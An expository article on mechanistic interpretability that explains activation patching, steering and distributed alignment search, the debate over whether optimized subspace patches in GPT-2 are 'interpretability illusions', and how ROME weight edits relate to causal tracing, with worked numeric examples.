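# When optimized interventions change a model in ways its natural activations never do

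## Interventions, natural activations and three ways to read a success

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its main experimental tool is the intervention, in which researchers change some of the numbers inside a network while it runs to see how this affects the output. If changing a certain set of numbers turns the answer "Rome" into "Paris", those numbers were probably related to the city.

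Researchers can choose the change by hand, copy it from another run, or let an optimizer search for one that produces the output they want. Optimized interventions are often much more effective, and some produce effects that nobody has obtained from an ordinary input. It is then unclear what the success is evidence of. The network may already have had the ability, the search may have found a part of the network that ordinary text doesn't use, or the search may have created the behaviour.

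### What there is to change

A language model such as GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The difference between two logits, say for "Paris" and "Rome", is a common measure of which answer is more likely under the model and by how much.

A stack of layers turns the text into the scores. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every position has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position.

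Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP layer expands the residual stream from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the down-projection to return to 768. Because the down-projection maps 3,072 numbers to 768, the vector it multiplies can change in many directions without changing the MLP layer's output. These directions are called causally disconnected.

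### Patching and steering

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, needs two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt, the source, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, the base, but overwrites the activation at one site (a chosen layer and position) with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the site carries something about the landmark. Repeating this at every site maps where the model processes the landmark. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure would map where the model represents the language instead.

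Copying the entire activation at a site is whole-state patching. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies along chosen directions. For a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, a base activation h_b and a source activation h_s, the patched activation is

h_b + v vᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The number vᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the distance between the two runs' activations along v. The patch moves the base activation that far along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

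Suppose activations have only two numbers, with h_b = (1, 2) and h_s = (6, 2), and we patch along v = (0.6, 0.8). The difference between the runs is (5, 0), and its component along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The patched activation is therefore (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). The second number was 2 in both runs, so it carried no information about which prompt was running, but the patch raised it to 4.4. If later layers use the second number, the output can change because of a value that neither run produced.

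The patched point lies 3 from the base and 4 from the source, which are 5 apart. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a patched activation always lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from h_b to h_s. The edit is therefore never longer than the ordinary difference between the two runs, so checking its size would not reveal anything odd.

Steering does without the source prompt. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength λ and replaces the activation h by

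h + λv

usually at every token position. A common recipe for v, which Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, analyse, is to take the average activation over one set of prompts and subtract the average over a contrasting set. In the example above, steering the base with λ = 3 gives the same point as the patch did, and λ = 10 gives (7, 10). In patching, the two prompts determine how hard the push is. In steering the researcher decides.

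### Training the intervention

Researchers can also find the vector v by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the desired one. They then compute how a small change in each entry of v would affect the loss, move v slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat this over many examples. The model's weights stay frozen.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known way of training a subspace patch, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from the hypothesis that a network is carrying out a particular small program with named variables. In their simplest example, the program takes two true-or-false inputs and answers "true" if both are true. The network they compare it with gets every case right. It codes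 true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive.

To test whether the first hidden number stands for the first input, we can copy it from a source input, (true, true), into a base input, (false, true). If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to "true". The base's hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and the source's first hidden number is 0.60, so the patched sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. The answer stays "false", and the hypothesis fails. If we instead undo the 20-degree rotation, copy the first coordinate, and rotate back, the sum is 0.08 and the answer is "true". The network does hold the first input separately, along a direction that mixes its two neurons.

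In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched network gives that answer as often as possible. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patches after which the network gives the predicted answer ÷ all patches

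On a harder task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with DAS, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons. This is a real advantage, since a method limited to individual neurons would have missed the structure.

IIA has two limits. It measures only which answer the network gives, so a patch that barely switches the answer scores the same as one that pushes the output far past anything the source run would give. It also describes the network only under intervention. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that a hypothesis with an IIA of 100% faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Some of those interventions may well move the network to points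 like (2.8, 4.4).

### What counts as natural

Critics of an intervention often say that it puts the network in an unnatural state. They can mean at least three things by this, and the differences explain much of the disagreement.

The strictest meaning is that no prompt produces exactly that activation. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so its prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous activation space. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely misses all of them. This standard is very demanding, because even a change far too small to affect any output would generally miss them too.

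A looser meaning is that the activation is unlike those the model produces on some dataset. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use this meaning in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* and prove that patching tends to produce such activations. Suppose the activations for a dataset fill a disc of radius r. If the source is at the rightmost point of the disc and the base is at the top, copying the first coordinate from the source and keeping the second from the base gives a point outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They extend the argument to nearly every shape, except boxes whose sides line up with the coordinates. So with enough pairs of inputs, copying only some coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the typical region.

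Tanyel and Ayvaz use a third standard, which applies to effects rather than points. They count an effect as the network's own if whole-state patching at the same site produces it, because copying the whole state involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed. Any effect a learned intervention has beyond that is its excess.

An intervention can pass one of these tests and fail another. A small push with a steering vector may stay well within the typical region even though no prompt produces that exact activation. Whole-state patching passes the third test by definition, and each vector it inserts comes from a real prompt. But the surrounding activations come from a different prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces the combination. This mismatch can visibly affect the model's answer. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the states at the adjective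 and the verb of a short movie review, and at two layers this moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review did. Activations can also look ordinary at the intervention site and still set off unusual computation in later layers. Liu and Chen (2026) built such cases on purpose in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

All three standards depend on which inputs are considered, which makes "never" hard to establish. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and experiments try only a few hundred or a few thousand. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) defines a direction as dormant if exchanging its values between inputs from a stated distribution hardly changes the output, while some other value would change it a lot. A direction is therefore dormant only relative to particular inputs.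 For example, when Liu and Chen added silent units to a model, they set each unit's threshold just above the highest value it received on their benchmark prompts, which doesn't guarantee that the unit stays silent on other prompts.

Dormancy also doesn't show that a component is foreign to the model's normal workings. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little to a task on ordinary prompts. When a researcher disables the head that usually performs the task, the backup heads make up for much of the loss.

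### Three readings of a success

Suppose a trained vector makes a model do something that no prompt has yet made it do.

One possibility is that the intervention brings out a latent capability, an ability that the weights already encode but ordinary prompts fail to elicit. If so, a better prompt, or one with worked examples, should produce the behaviour too. A vector trained on a few cases should also work on cases outside its training set, because the network supplies most of the skill. The same procedure should fail on a network that never learned the skill.

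The intervention may instead succeed through a hidden pathway, which is downstream computation that the intervention triggers but a given set of natural inputs does not. The model's weights already contain this pathway. Whole-state patching at the same site should then have little effect, because it can only transfer activations that those inputs produce. Later layers should also show unusual activity, either in single units or in how units combine. Blocking that activity should remove the intervention's effect without changing the model's ordinary answers.

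The method may instead have created the effect. A trained vector can itself hold a fair amount of information, and a large network has many computations that an optimizer can alter. If this is what happened, the result should match the training objective, so training for a larger or quite different effect should produce it. Adding trainable parameters should improve the results. The method should also work nearly as well on networks with random weights, but less well on inputs unlike its training data.

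These readings overlap. A hidden pathway starts to look like a latent capability once someone finds a prompt that activates it, and Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest searching for such prompts to tell whether a pathway belongs to the intervention or to the network. Finding one settles the question, but a failed search doesn't, because about 10⁴⁷ prompts remain untested. The dispute is also partly about terminology. Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion when a patch works by activating a dormant direction. Wu and colleagues doubt that the evidence shows this happening in real language models, but say that if it did happen, they would regard it as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

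The output is enough to show that a vector can control a behaviour, whatever route the effect takes through the model. The claim that the vector shows how the model normally computes the behaviour is much stronger, and the output cannot establish it because all three readings predict that output. Subspace patching appealed to researchers partly because it seemed to provide both control and explanation, but the central argument of Makelov and colleagues is that an intervention can control a behaviour without explaining it. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain implant that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, which reveals little about how the brain normally moves it. They conclude that, in safety testing, an attack that needs access to a model's activations does not show that a user who can only type could achieve the same.

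Control may not be enough even for someone who only wants to switch off a harmful behaviour, because an edit trained to remove a behaviour is also an optimized intervention. Such an edit might suppress the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use for it and leave the usual route in place. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility but have not tested it.

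## A direction in GPT-2 that seems to carry name position

Much of the dispute over optimized interventions began with a network small enough to check by hand. Makelov and colleagues built it in 2023 to show how a patch can have exactly the right effect without changing the part of the network that normally produces that effect. They then reported a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues replied that neither case should be called an illusion.

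### Three hidden units

The network takes one number x and multiplies it by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units. It then adds the units up with the weights w₂ = (0, 2, 1):

x → h = (x, 0, x) → y = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input through the third unit. The first unit also equals x, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit has an outgoing weight of 2 but stays at 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

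Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5).

| Direction of the patch | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

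The last patch makes the network produce the output for an input of 5, although the third unit still has its old value of 1. The second unit now has the value 2, which no input produces.

A patch along a direction v needs two things to work. The two runs must differ along v, or there is nothing to copy, and moving along v must change the output. The trouble is that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions. Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and let v = d cos α + m sin α. The runs don't differ along m, so the patch moves the activation along v by cos α · dᵀ(h_s − h_b). A share sin α of that movement goes along m. The change along the dormant direction is therefore

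sin α cos α · dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

If α is 0°, v is purely disconnected and the movement has no effect, while at 90° v is purely dormant and there is no movement. Between these angles, the difference along d pushes the activation along m. The push is largest at 45°, where it is half of the difference along d. In the small network that difference is 4, so the second unit rises by 2, which is multiplied by its weight of 2 to give the missing 4 in the output.

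### Mary and John

The real case uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. On Makelov and colleagues' test prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right name about 91% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.3 higher than the other name's, a difference that corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1.

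Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads the model uses. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mostly encodes where the repeated name first appeared, and amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read the signal, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

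Since the signal has only two values, a single direction could hold it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts and tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training.

Each test pair is the same sentence with the two names in the first clause swapped. "Mary" is the right answer to both versions. But if a patch transfers only the position signal, the model will ignore the first name in a sentence where that name is Mary, and answer "John". A successful patch therefore produces an answer that neither prompt would give by itself.

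The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). Take the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, before and after the patch:

FLDD = 1 − (difference after ÷ difference before)

An FLDD of 0% means the patch didn't change the difference between the two names' logits, and 100% means it made the logits equal. Above 100%, the model favors the wrong name. A negative value means the patch strengthened the model's preference for the right one. Makelov and colleagues also report interchange accuracy, the share of patches that flip the answer, which is the IIA for this task.

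| Patch at the last token of layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
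| The rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the entire MLP activation slightly helps the model get the right answer, but copying only one learned direction in it removes almost half of the model's preference for that answer. A drop that size would take odds of 27 to 1 down to about 6 to 1.

### The null-space test

The causally disconnected directions of an MLP layer form the null space of its down-projection, the set of vectors the matrix maps to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the null space takes up at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. Any learned direction splits into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and the test is to patch along the perpendicular part alone. Makelov and colleagues reason that if the model really stores name position along the direction, removing the part that cannot affect later layers should do little harm.

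Here it cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Other measurements fit this account. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the formula above favours. The null-space part separates the two name orders much more cleanly than the other part. On ordinary prompts, the MLP layer's output along the direction that the name movers read hardly depends on name order. After the patch, it depends strongly on name order, with the opposite sign.

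Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces, in case the MLP layer stores name position in many dimensions and a single direction is too crude to find it. The subspace in the MLP layer reached an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its 100 directions into its two parts and patched all 200 directions as one subspace, so that differences inside the null space could no longer change anything outside it. The FLDD dropped to 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the FLDD little, from 190% to 200%.

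Their most telling experiment used an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the trained layer's. They left the trained layer in place and trained a direction in the random layer's activations. When they patched along that direction, they added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the trained layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the trained layer did. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the trained layer is no evidence that the trained layer has learned anything about them. They conclude that the effect comes from where the layer sits in the network. The later layers were still trained, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a patch could have this effect in a completely untrained network.

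### The direction they accept

Makelov and colleagues think the direction that DAS found in the residual stream faithfully represents name position, so they did not conclude that DAS is useless. Their evidence that the direction is faithful includes much more than its larger effect.

The researchers first built a comparison direction without DAS. The name movers determine the answer by attending to one name or the other, so the researchers computed which change to the residual stream would shift that attention most. Patching along this gradient direction gave an FLDD of 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, where 1 means the directions are identical and two random directions would score about 0.03.

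The null-space test had to be adjusted because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can affect some later component. As a stand-in, they took the 192 dimensions that three name movers use to compute where to attend. The DAS direction has 91% of its length in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction, and removing the rest only lowered the FLDD from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also checked which heads write along the direction, and only the four that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values for the two name orders.

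One reason to trust this site more is that everything the model computes at the last token goes into the residual stream there, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. At an MLP layer, the signal can bypass the patch through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend running searches like DAS at bottlenecks like the residual stream, and some later researchers have followed this advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own patching experiments by citing the advice and by noting that its method chooses subspaces for their independence from one another, not for the size of their effect.

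Even the accepted direction, like the rejected one, has a larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same site, so both show an excess in Tanyel and Ayvaz's sense.

### Why there should be many more

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. Suppose an early head writes a feature into the residual stream along some direction r, a later head reads it, and an MLP layer in between plays no part. A misleading patch then requires two things.

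The MLP layer must be able to write along r. It can, because the down-projection in GPT-2 has full rank, so for any vector in the residual stream, some change to the hidden activation produces it. The hidden activation must also vary with the feature inside the null space. This is likely, since the layer takes the residual stream as its input and expands it to four times as many numbers. The nonlinear function could in principle scramble the information, so the researchers ran GPT-2 Small on web text and compared the geometry of the activations before and after the function, keeping only the null-space part. A linear fit explained about 80% of the variance or more in every layer except layer 0.

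The researchers support this argument with some measurements but do not prove it. They looked for the effect in two settings, the name task and factual recall. If they are right, finding an effective direction in an MLP layer tells us almost nothing about what that layer does. They also show that these patches correspond closely to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights.

### The reply

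Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, accept that such directions will be common but object to calling them illusions. For their first argument, they apply the null-space test to the small network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the obviously correct direction.

The null space of w₂ contains every vector (a, b, c) with 2b + c = 0. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) inside the null space and (0, 0.4, 0.2) perpendicular to it. Wu and colleagues patch from 5 into 1 with the perpendicular part alone, multiplying it by its dot product with the difference (4, 0, 4), which is 0.8. This adds (0, 0.32, 0.16) to the base state and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test the correct direction is also an illusion.

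The 20% loss depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it. The vector's length is about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching the subspace that the vector spans, which requires rescaling it first. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss, because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5.

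That doesn't fix the test, because outside the null space, the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 differs from the correct direction only in length. With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40%, twice as much as the correct one. Either way, the null-space test cannot pick out the bad direction, even in the network meant to illustrate the problem.

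GPT-2's name-position signal can bypass the MLP layer, whereas the small network's signal runs through the hidden layer, in the third unit. To copy GPT-2's arrangement, we can move the third unit out of the hidden layer and into a connection that skips it. The hidden layer is then (x, 0), and the output is twice the second unit plus x. Patching from 5 into 1 along (1, 1)/√2 gives the hidden state (3, 2) and the output 5. Patching only the part outside the null space, which is now just the second unit, gives 1, as does patching the whole hidden layer. The GPT-2 results have the same pattern, and the test identifies it correctly. Wu and colleagues' counterexample therefore shows that the test is not a general definition of an illusion, but it weakens the MLP result much less.

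Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that the states inputs can produce form a shape in activation space, which in the small network is the line through (1, 0, 1). This shape need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next layer, so activations will naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores. A method for finding distributed representations will pick up that variation, and they see this as a plain fact about how networks represent things.

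The variation is natural, but the patched state usually isn't. Neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the result of patching the correct unit, is on the line through (1, 0, 1). But every unit in (1, 0, 5) has a value that some input gives it, while no input gives the second unit the value it has in (3, 2, 1). This counts against the patch that produces (3, 2, 1) only if we have reason to think the three units are the right things to examine separately.

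### How much is 46.7%?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that GPT-2 shows much of an effect to explain. The MLP direction changes the answer in 4.2% of cases, while the model gets over 90% of the prompts right. In their work on Alpaca, a larger model, they had found accuracies of around 85%. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

They distrust FLDD because it is a ratio. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50% although nothing of interest has happened. The example is correct, but it starts from a logit difference of 0.02, whereas the average in the name task is 3.3. Partial effects also matter because, as Makelov and colleagues had pointed out, four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading, so a single component can matter a good deal without being able to flip the answer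 alone.

Wu and colleagues' reanalysis supports this. They trained DAS directions at seven kinds of site across the layers of GPT-2 Small, using 200 pairs. After layer 8 they reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations, nearly the same as the original results. They traced the signal mainly to the attention part of layer 8. The residual stream going into the layer scored about 11%, the attention output 48%, and the residual stream coming out 69%. When they trained on one layer-8 head at a time, every head scored 0%. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, scored below 20% even when combined. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many heads. But if an important head can score 0%, a score of 4% doesn't establish that the MLP layer plays no role.

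DAS reached 4% in the MLP layer's hidden activations but 0% in its output. Makelov and colleagues' account would predict a lower figure for the output, which has no comparable null space for a patch to use, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the recall of facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and evaluated it on that same pair. The direction often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part. Wu and colleagues ran no new experiment on this task, but they point out that a direction trained on one pair need only implement "return the source's answer". It would probably not work for any other fact, and such a trivial program explains nothing about the model. They would want the direction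 to be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. This was already done for the name task, so the criticism doesn't apply there.

They also object to using the clean separation between activations for the two name orders as evidence, because an activation can correlate with a concept without influencing the output. That is true, but the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% comes from an intervention and doesn't depend on the correlation.

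### Which direction is the real one?

The best argument against the word "illusion" appears in Makelov and colleagues' own appendix. They describe the small network's hidden layer with three new perpendicular directions in place of the original units:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

The network computes exactly what it did before, but now d₁, the suspicious direction, varies with the input and passes it to the output. The direction d₂ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The direction d₃ is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. The original third unit is a mixture of d₂ and d₃, so it is now the one that fits the description of an illusion.

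Wu and colleagues make a similar point by writing the network's output as x − x + x. Under this description, the network copies its input in two ways, and a patch can use either copy. They say interventions on additional hidden directions could distinguish the two descriptions in such a small network, but they expect that a large model will usually have several fully correct descriptions.

The same ambiguity exists in the MLP layer. Patching the small network along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes its output by −4, the opposite of the +4 from (1, 1, 0)/√2. The layer could therefore contain two working representations of the input that always cancel. Copying the whole layer would then show no effect because it changes both at once. Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously because others have found attention heads that partly cancel each other. They consider it unlikely here because near-perfect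 cancellation would have to occur in MLP layers throughout the network, and even when the weights are random.

Makelov and colleagues' case rests on a judgment about which parts of the model to analyze separately. Swapping the roles in GPT-2, as in the small network, would require mixing the MLP layer's activations with those of the residual stream or the attention heads. They argue against this because heads and MLP layers have turned out to do different kinds of work, but they admit that the label "illusory" becomes much more tenuous if such mixing is allowed. The two sides are also closer than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the version that Makelov and colleagues published at a 2024 conference. That version keeps both the results and the label "illusory".

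The GPT-2 evidence supports a mixed reading. The route from the MLP layer's output to the name movers is part of the trained model, and the patch sends values through it that ordinary name prompts don't produce, so it is a hidden pathway. The search creates the connection between name order and that pathway, and can do so just as well with random weights. Neither side's measurements suggest that the layer-8 MLP passes the repeated name's position to the name movers when the model runs normally.

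Avoiding null spaces may not be enough to prevent this kind of mistake. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that makes verbs agree with the number of their subject ("the key is", "the keys are"). They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing. A direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number would let a patch change "is" to "are" by swapping "man" for "woman", as if gender determined the verb. In a real model, directions that happen to separate inputs by gender can take the neuron's place. Using DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, Sutter and colleagues found such false features in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The direction that changes the output need not be dormant, because the model already uses it on ordinary text,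 and the direction that supplies the signal need not lie in any null space.

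## Fact edits that work where the fact is not stored

A subspace patch changes a single run, not the weights. Researchers can also edit the weights so that the model outputs, from then on, that the Space Needle is in Paris, for example. The best-known method uses whole-state patching to find a layer that seems to store the fact, then edits that layer. The edits usually work, but they work about as well at layers where patching finds little trace of the fact. Makelov and colleagues' work on MLP layers helps explain why.

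### How tracing picks a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both halves of the method. The locating half, causal tracing, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
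- In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and token.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual-stream activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

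### How a rank-one change writes a fact

The editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the down-projection W of one MLP layer as a lookup table, in which the hidden activation is the key and W times the key is the value the layer outputs.

1. The researchers find the key k for the subject. They run the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and average the hidden activations at the name's last token.
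2. They find a target output t by gradient descent. They put a trainable vector in place of the layer's output at that token and adjust it until the model answers "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. They change W so that k now produces t:

W′ = W + (t − Wk)bᵀ, where b = C⁻¹k ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how hidden activations vary on Wikipedia text. Since bᵀk = 1, the new matrix gives W′k = Wk + (t − Wk) = t. For any other hidden activation x, the edit adds t − Wk multiplied by bᵀx. The change has rank one because it only adds multiples of one vector. This choice of b keeps bᵀx as small as possible for typical activations, which limits the damage to other facts.

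Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not change, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over facts, the edits generalized best at layer 18, near the peak of the tracing effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew where the model stores facts.

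### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Tracing effects and edit success can agree on average even if tracing gives no useful information about a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared the two for each fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 than for facts with a weak one.

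They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure was the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. They rescaled the tracing effect so that a full recovery of the original probability scores 1. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

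At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that editors normally change. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both:

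| Edit and measure | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME inserts a false fact, original prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME inserts a false fact, reworded prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| ROME erases the true fact | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning of five layers restores the true fact on a noisy prompt | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

Hase and colleagues designed the task in the last row to resemble tracing as closely as possible, but tracing still added only 3.2 points. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it can't be explained simply by every layer holding a bit of every fact.

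The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, where no later attention head can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. The reworded prompts are a better test because the choice of layer leaves most of the variation unexplained, but tracing accounted for only 2.4 percentage points of it.

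Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a fact. But if that is true, a successful edit at one of those layers is not good evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

### From a patch to an edit

Makelov and colleagues explain the mechanism in more detail by showing that a one-dimensional patch in an MLP layer has a matching rank-one edit. For example, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the base and "The Colosseum is in" as the source, one can patch the hidden activation at the last token of the subject.

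1. The patch moves the base activation h_b along v by vᵀ(h_s − h_b).
2. The down-projection turns this movement into a change in the layer's output, a = vᵀ(h_s − h_b) · Wv.
3. A rank-one edit replaces W by W + abᵀ. On the unpatched activation h_b, this changes the layer's output by a(bᵀh_b).
4. If bᵀh_b = 1, the edit and the patch change the output at that token by exactly the same amount.

Many vectors b meet this condition. ROME's formula, with h_b as the key, gives the one that disturbs other activations least, so the matching edit is a ROME edit with target output Wh_b + a.

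We can try this on the small network whose hidden layer is (x, 0) and whose output is twice the second unit plus x. Patching from 5 into 1 added 4 to that output. For the matching edit, W = (0, 2), a = 4 and we can choose b = (1, 0), which gives W′ = (4, 2). The input 1 now produces 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 = 5 without any patch. The hidden layer, which contributed nothing to the output before the edit, now contributes 4. The edit also makes an input of 2 produce 10 instead of 2, a side effect that is hard to avoid with so few units. A large model has thousands of hidden dimensions that can help distinguish one subject from another.

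An edit also differs from a patch by acting at every token. Makelov and colleagues checked whether this matters for the directions they had trained on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, covering eight kinds of relation. When they replaced each patch with its matching edit, the success rates and logit differences barely changed. Copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on these facts, unlike patching along the trained directions.

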